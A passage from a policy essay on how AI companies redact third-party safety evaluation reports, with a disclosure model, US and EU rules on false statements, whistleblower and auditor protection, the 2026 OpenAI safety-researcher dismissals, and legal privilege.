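| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | The same | Confidential information, security of the service, public security, harm to users |
| Who receives the reasons | The public, as far as secrecy allows | The public, as far as secrecy allows | The regulators |
| Who is entitled to the full text | Nobody outside the company | The auditor | The auditor, the national regulator and the Commission |

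The EU's grounds are broader, since "confidential information" covers much more than trade secrets. An authority with power over the company can compare the full and public versions, which limits abuse. If a company removed the 20% figure in the monitoring example, the Commission would see the figure, the reason for removing it and the public report without it. The Commission does not have to approve removals in advance, so the public might wait a long time for a correction. But it can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

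### Publication terms in the 2026 agreements

No law on redaction covers the reports that embedded evaluators are writing now, so what a company may remove depends on its contract with the evaluator. METR published work under three different sets of terms with Anthropic in about nine weeks.

On 1 September, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic had more power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved its methodology in response to comments, but did not change its conclusions. METR had agreed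 to those terms before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

Under the newer agreement, Anthropic has no veto but, according to METR, can redact any non-public information. Information should not be removed just because it is non-public, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, including the failures. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

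Anthropic redacted far more under these better terms than under the old ones. The October review relied only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on much more sensitive records. These included measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The amount of redacted text is a poor guide to a company's openness, because a company that shows an evaluator very little has little to redact.

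Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because evidence of what speeds up AI research could also show other developers how to do it. It also fits the company's public call for a slower pace. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can hardly separate the two motives. METR could still publish its unwelcome finding about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that the aim was not to hide bad news.

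METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but not what it shows. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to make, and notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether progress will speed up further.

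Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI see the report in advance and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, and can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes over redactions can go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, but Transluce's announcement does not specify who makes the final decision if the dispute continues.

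OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter because it covers even harmless statistics that reveal no secrets. Mowshowitz points out that scores for Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by steady progress, but that scores including its internal models show progress accelerating. A report under Transluce's terms could include only the public models' scores, so readers would not see the acceleration.

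The ban may also conflict with Transluce's right to describe the effect of restrictions. If Transluce wrote that its conclusion would have been worse had it been free to discuss an internal model, it would disclose a result about that model. The agreement would work better if the ban ended when OpenAI released the model and always allowed a one-line statement that the withheld results contradicted Transluce's published conclusion.

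Evaluators also need to know whether they can use what employees tell them. OpenAI's assessors have the right to request formal statements, which are better evidence than remembered remarks and harder for the company to deny later. But if an evaluator could publish only what OpenAI had confirmed, OpenAI could suppress a fact by declining to confirm it, and no blacked-out line in the report would show that anything was missing. An evaluator should at least be free to report that it asked for a statement and did not get one. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public should cover such a refusal.

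The agreements differ most clearly in who receives the full report. Under Transluce's agreement, it goes to the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation, and no public authority receives a copy.

A company can also withhold information by leaving it out of the document. In its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR listed evidence it had seen that the report omitted, and noted that it had not reviewed whether the omissions were appropriate. For the 2025 pilot report, by contrast, METR had reviewed the redactions and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. A company that expects scrutiny of its redactions has a reason to omit information instead, because no rule requires it to mark omissions.

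Whether disclosure or secrecy is the default also affects how much becomes public. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and could then disclose only the non-public information that the company approved. Under a redaction clause, the company has to find a passage and ask for its removal, so more is published when the company is busy or indifferent.

### What a gap tells readers

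Readers who are sceptical when a company withholds a result can push companies to publish even bad results without a law requiring it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who cannot lie but can stay silent. Suppose an audit produces a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and companies publish only scores above 50. Readers then assume that a silent company scored 25 on average. A company that scored 40 therefore does better by publishing, as does every other company above 25. Readers then assume that the companies still silent scored 12.5 on average, which leads more companies to publish, and so on until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

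Readers cannot be sure that a company withholding information has something to hide if it may have an innocent reason. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines managers who may have no information to disclose, so investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding something. Likewise, when rules allow redaction on legitimate grounds, readers cannot tell whether a company redacted a passage on those grounds or to conceal a problem.

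Suppose that such a ground blocks publication with probability p, whatever the score, and that readers never learn when this has happened. Otherwise the company can choose, and it publishes if its score is higher than t, the score readers would assume if they saw a gap.

Readers who see a gap know that it has two possible causes. A share p of all audits has a legitimate ground, and those scores average 50. In a further share, (1 − p) × t/100, the company is hiding a score below t, and those scores average t/2. The readers' estimate is the weighted average of the two:

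t = [50p + (1 − p)(t/100)(t/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(t/100)]

Writing s for t/100 and multiplying out gives (1 − p)s² + 2ps − p = 0. The positive solution is s = (√p − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to √p/(1 + √p). The company therefore hides every score below

t = 100√p/(1 + √p)

With p at 4%, √p is 0.2 and the company hides scores below 16.7. Out of 1,000 audits, 40 have a legitimate ground for redaction, and their scores average 50. In another 160, the company redacts the score because it is low, and these scores average 8.3. The average over all 200 redacted scores is 16.7, so a company with exactly that score does equally well by hiding or disclosing it.

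| Chance of a legitimate ground (p) | The company hides scores below | Audits with a gap | Audits with a gap and no legitimate ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 4% | 16.7 | 20% | 16% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% | 25% |

The share of audits with a gap is always √p, where p is the share with a legitimate reason for one. When p is 4%, four out of five gaps therefore have no legitimate reason. Narrowing the grounds for redaction helps, but cutting p from 25% to 4% only reduces the share of audits with unjustified gaps from 25% to 16%, because a false excuse is still somewhat plausible when legitimate reasons are rare.

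Independent checking helps more. If a referee read every redaction and rejected all the unjustified ones, readers could trust that each remaining gap had a valid ground. A referee who catches nine unjustified redactions in ten is nearly as good. With p at 4%, the company would try to hide more, everything below about 35, because readers would be less suspicious of gaps. But most attempts would fail, and unjustified gaps would fall from 16% of audits to 3.4%. With p at 25%, the same referee would reduce them to 3.5%. Checking is therefore the main protection against dishonest redaction, while narrow grounds reduce how much honest companies withhold. Narrow grounds should also make the referee's job easier, since a vague ground is hard to reject.

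These figures assume that the company cannot falsify a score it publishes, faces no penalty for rejected redactions, and cares only about how safe readers think it is. They also assume that readers know p and draw the right conclusion from a gap. If readers instead took every redaction as innocent, they would assume a score of 50, and the company would hide everything below that. At 4%, unjustified gaps would then appear in 48% of audits.

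The model also assumes that legitimate grounds for redaction are unrelated to the score, which is doubtful for AI. An account of a successful attack on a safeguard contains more that needs redacting than an account of a failed one. Gaps would then be evidence of a bad result even when the company was honest, and readers should be more suspicious than the formula suggests. It is also not always clear what a company wants readers to believe, since evidence that AI is greatly speeding up its research might alarm regulators but please investors.

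### How to limit redaction

The easiest remedy is an impact statement, in which the auditor tells readers whether the redactions matter, as METR did in November. Such a statement reveals no secrets and gives readers an outsider's judgment on gaps that would otherwise go unexplained.

METR could tell readers that its findings depended on redacted evidence, but the statement would be more useful if METR could also tell them whether the full text would make them more or less worried. In the model with p at 4%, a company with a score of 5 hides it, and readers assume the score is 16.7. They would assume 8.3 if the auditor could always reveal whether a hidden score was above or below 50. The contract would have to protect this added information from redaction, because it is also based on non-public information. Readers would also have to trust the auditor, who may hope to be invited back.

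The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for a "time-limited redaction process", which could mean that the company must finish its review quickly or that the redactions expire. A deadline prevents a company from delaying a report indefinitely, and Illinois already has a 30-day one. Expiry suits redactions whose justification weakens over time. There is little reason to hide a security flaw once staff have fixed it, and less reason to hide an internal model's results once the company has released the model. Personal details and instructions for making weapons should stay redacted.

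Neither Illinois nor California requires a company to publish redacted text later, and after five years the company may destroy the original of most documents. A better rule would require the company to publish the text after five years unless the ground for redacting it still applied. Publication would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model, but a company would be more careful about hiding a finding that would later be published under its name.

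An independent referee could stop a bad redaction before publication, as the European Medicines Agency does for clinical reports. METR's review of the 2025 pilot report came close to this, but METR could only give an opinion. The referee would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a detail about training would help a competitor, and would have to know roughly what competitors already know, which few people outside the companies do. Reviewing hundreds of passages could also delay a report until it was no longer useful, so the referee might review only those that the auditor disputes.

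A referee could also consider benefits that the company has no reason to weigh. Cotra argues that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. These documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a safeguard and test it on its own models. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a disaster but gain much less from faster progress, also need the evidence to help set safety standards. A redaction that hides a training technique from competitors may also hide a way of monitoring models.

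Giving regulators the full report avoids most of the argument about what the public may see. Similarly, inspectors from the US audit regulator read complete work papers from China without publishing them. Every extra copy adds some risk of a leak, and a regulator with too few experts might file the report unread. Even so, a company would have to consider that a regulator with the power to fine it could compare the full and redacted versions.

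Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should seek the full report of METR's November assessment, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could work for one important report, but politicians would have to take an interest each time. A standing duty to hand over the complete text would remove that dependence. Illinois could create this duty by amending only one paragraph, since its Act already protects the full report from public requests.

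## Duties to tell the truth and protection for those who do

A report with nothing blacked out can still mislead its readers if the company lied to the auditor or left out something important. California and Illinois ban certain false statements by AI developers and protect some employees who expose them, but outside auditors have much less protection.

### Bans on false statements

California and Illinois have almost identical bans on false statements by frontier developers. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework. California's ban, in SB 53, already applies, and the Illinois General Assembly's version takes effect on 1 January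 2027.

Under the California and Illinois laws, only large developers face civil penalties. A smaller company that lied about a frontier model's risks would break both laws but pay nothing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in Illinois it rises to $3 million after the first violation. The penalty applies to the company, so an engineer who lied to an auditor would not risk a fine. In the UK, by contrast, someone who misleads a financial auditor can go to prison.

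The bans are also limited to catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A false claim that a chatbot rarely encourages self-harm would fall outside both bans, though consumer protection law might apply.

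A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that told the auditor in good faith that its list of 400 deployments was complete could still break the law if nobody had checked the list against the computing records.

Neither ban mentions publication, so a lie told privately to an auditor appears to break the law. The plain wording favours this reading, although a company could object that the bans sit among duties to publish documents and that lawmakers had public claims in mind. In Illinois, the audit covers compliance with the section that contains the ban, so an auditor who catches a material lie should report it as a deviation. California requires no audit, and an evaluator there could reveal the lie only if the contract allowed it.

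### True statements that mislead

US securities law has long dealt with companies that tell the truth selectively. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that, under the rule at issue, investors could sue over half-truths, which are true statements that leave out important context, but not over pure omissions, where a company stays silent on a subject. Courts need not read the AI laws the same way, but the word "misleading" would add little to "false" if it did not cover half-truths.

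In the example of the 200 test runs, the company could truthfully tell the auditor, "The model failed in 3 of these 150 runs." This statement is misleading if the auditor would take the 150 runs for a complete or fair sample. The omission is material because including the missing runs raises the failure rate from 2% to 6%, above the company's limit for release. If staff add that they left out 50 runs from an earlier checkpoint, the auditor can ask for them. But if staff hand over the 150 runs without comment, they have arguably made no statement at all. The auditor should therefore ask in writing whether these are all the runs. A false "yes" would be a false statement, and the auditor could report a refusal to answer as a scope limitation.

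Opinions can mislead too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume it had a better basis. "We believe the risk is low" could mislead in the same way if nobody had tested the model.

Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would be a harder case. The claim left out the doubt in the private version, and lawyers could dispute whether the omission was materially misleading and whether the speed of research counts as catastrophic risk.

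In October 2026, House Democrats complained about an omission by OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Rep. Casar did not mention these warnings. Whether the omission was a half-truth or mere silence depends on what Casar had asked and how OpenAI described its precautions.

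### Which employees the law protects

Employees are often the only people who know what a company has left out. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that in June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff led an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise safety concerns, internally and in public, without fear of retaliation. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI to the SEC. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators then asked about employee agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz published, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether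 OpenAI followed such policies itself.

SB 53 and the Illinois Act meet part of these demands. Both protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In Illinois, the employee can tell the state's emergency agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. California's list omits the emergency agency but is otherwise the same. Neither list includes outside auditors, journalists or the public.

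Illinois employees may have another source of protection, because the Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act. The new paragraph forbids retaliation against any employee, covered or not, who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Unlike the older paragraphs on reporting wrongdoing, it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that telling an auditor counts. One older paragraph protects disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, which could include an audit firm. But that protection seems to apply only if the supervisor then tells the employer, which an employee who fears retaliation would most want to avoid.

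In the monitoring example, the engineer who keeps the computing records knows that 12 deployments are missing from the list. That engineer may not be responsible for safety incidents and so may not be a covered employee. The amended Whistleblower Act could still protect the engineer for telling the auditor if the gap violated the AI law, for instance because the company had falsely claimed full coverage. Without such a claim or promise, there might be no violation to disclose.

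The Illinois AI law sets no penalty for retaliation and gives nobody a right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act. In California, a covered employee can sue under SB 53. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers in Illinois must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An auditor should ask for these reports, since they show what worried staff before any outsider asked. Reports to the state are less protected from disclosure because of an apparent drafting error. The Act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the section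 on whistleblowers is Section 20. A court might correct the mistake, but employees cannot be sure that it would.

### The OpenAI dismissals

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation. On 9 October, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

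The link to METR comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with the evaluator. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, said that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still writing its policies as the work went on. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

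Later reports focused on someone outside METR. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin reports that the company checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. That setting makes it hard for either side to prove what the chats contained. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

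In a letter dated 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The public accounts do not show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot explain without revealing secrets, but without an explanation, its remaining staff have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

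Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 would probably not protect what they told METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. It could protect warnings they gave their managers.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI announced new work with METR on 16 November, so the first fear did not come true. The second looks better founded, although the timing does not prove that the dismissals influenced the terms of Apollo's agreement. That agreement restricts whom Apollo's team can talk to. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits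 its conclusions.

One advantage of this condition is that an attestation is a statement by the company, so the bans on false statements should apply if it concerns catastrophic risk. But the process could expose the engineer, because OpenAI may be able to work out who mentioned the subject. A safer agreement would treat everything an employee tells the auditor in an interview as an authorised disclosure, which the company could not later punish as a leak. The researchers' letter similarly asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

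### Retaliation against auditors

Companies have several ways to punish an outside critic. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hateful posts on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X had sued to punish the group for its speech, but the group still had to defend itself. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. A company can also stop funding an evaluator or inviting it back.

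Non-disclosure agreements make it easier for companies to sue people who disclose information. They also have a proper use, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes them among the legal measures that protect confidential data. But SB 53 and the Illinois Act restrict only agreements that would silence employees. Illinois lets companies impose confidentiality on auditors, with no exception for reports to the state. An auditor could report a critical safety incident through the channel that Illinois must set up for the public, but the Act does not protect the auditor if the company then sues for breach of contract.

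A 2016 US federal law gives limited protection to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers claims under trade secret law but does not expressly cover breach of contract. An audit agreement should therefore say that nothing in it prevents the auditor from speaking to a regulator. European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and their staff as well as employees.

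### Safe harbours since 2024

A safe harbour protects researchers who act in good faith from legal action or loss of access. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The legal one is a promise by companies not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules for disclosing flaws, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Testing a safeguard often means asking for forbidden content, so a company's systems may mistake a researcher for an attacker. The paper suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers.

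US authorities have adopted only parts of this. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not bind companies and may not cover research on bias or deception. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety researchers from a copyright law against bypassing digital locks. The US Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. That finding strengthens the case for a technical safe harbour, since changing copyright law would not restore a researcher's suspended account.

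The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest in protecting evaluators. Companies that sign its chapter on systemic risk promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The promise is part of the commitments on monitoring released models, so it does not clearly protect an embedded evaluator who criticises an unreleased model.

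### Why companies may write less down

Even when penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers encourage people to speak, fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to keep records. If an engineer writes "this safeguard doesn't work" and the safeguard later fails, a victim's lawyer can use the note to show that the company knew. In a 2024 competition ruling, Judge Amit Mehta criticised Google for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail, including telling staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. An AI company that did the same would leave its auditor with little to examine.

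Illinois removes one reason for such caution by exempting incident reports, assessments of internal use, and auditors' work papers and full reports from freedom-of-information requests. But the exemption does not stop a court from ordering the company or the auditor to produce their own copies, so it protects more against journalists and competitors than against someone suing for damages.

Companies can use legal privilege to withhold documents from auditors. US courts generally hold that a company gives up the privilege when it shows confidential legal advice to an outside auditor, although documents that lawyers prepared for a lawsuit often remain protected. A company may therefore have an honest reason to withhold a lawyer's review of an incident. Since 2006, banks have been able to give privileged documents to their federal regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else.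 A similar rule for AI auditors would remove this reason for withholding documents without making them public.

Limited immunity would go further by reducing the penalty when a company reports its own failure. Suppose a company has broken a rule, the penalty is $1 million, and an outsider has a 10% chance of finding out. The expected cost of staying silent is $100,000, so confessing is cheaper only if the law cuts the penalty by more than 90%. But if confession always brought immunity, a company could break the rule, profit from it and confess just before the audit.

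US pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. Under a similar rule, an AI company that found 12 unmonitored deployments could qualify for a waiver if it told its auditor promptly, but not if it had hidden them.

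Critics of privilege and immunity can point to a 2006 ruling in which a federal judge found that US tobacco companies had used baseless claims of privilege to conceal documents while they deceived the public about smoking. An AI company could likewise send every embarrassing test result through its lawyers to claim privilege, or tell an auditor about a known danger mainly to keep that information out of court.

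A workable rule would protect what people say about an event but not the record of the event. Attorney-client privilege already works this way in principle, since it covers a conversation with a lawyer but not the facts discussed. Similarly, a 2005 US law on patient safety keeps hospitals' confidential analyses of errors out of most lawsuits, but not patients' original medical records. For OpenAI's decision to restart experiments before the Hugging Face attack, such a rule could protect an engineer's frank account to an auditor, while the incident tickets, server logs and approval would remain available to courts.

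The Illinois exemption makes no such distinction and never expires. If a company reported a serious incident and state officials did nothing, a journalist could not use a freedom-of-information request to obtain the report, even ten years later. From 2029 the state's emergency agency must send lawmakers and the governor an annual report on the incidents officials have reviewed. That report will contain only anonymous, combined information, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it. Letting the exemption lapse after a fixed period, except for details that would still be dangerous to release, would give the public a way to find out what officials knew and when.
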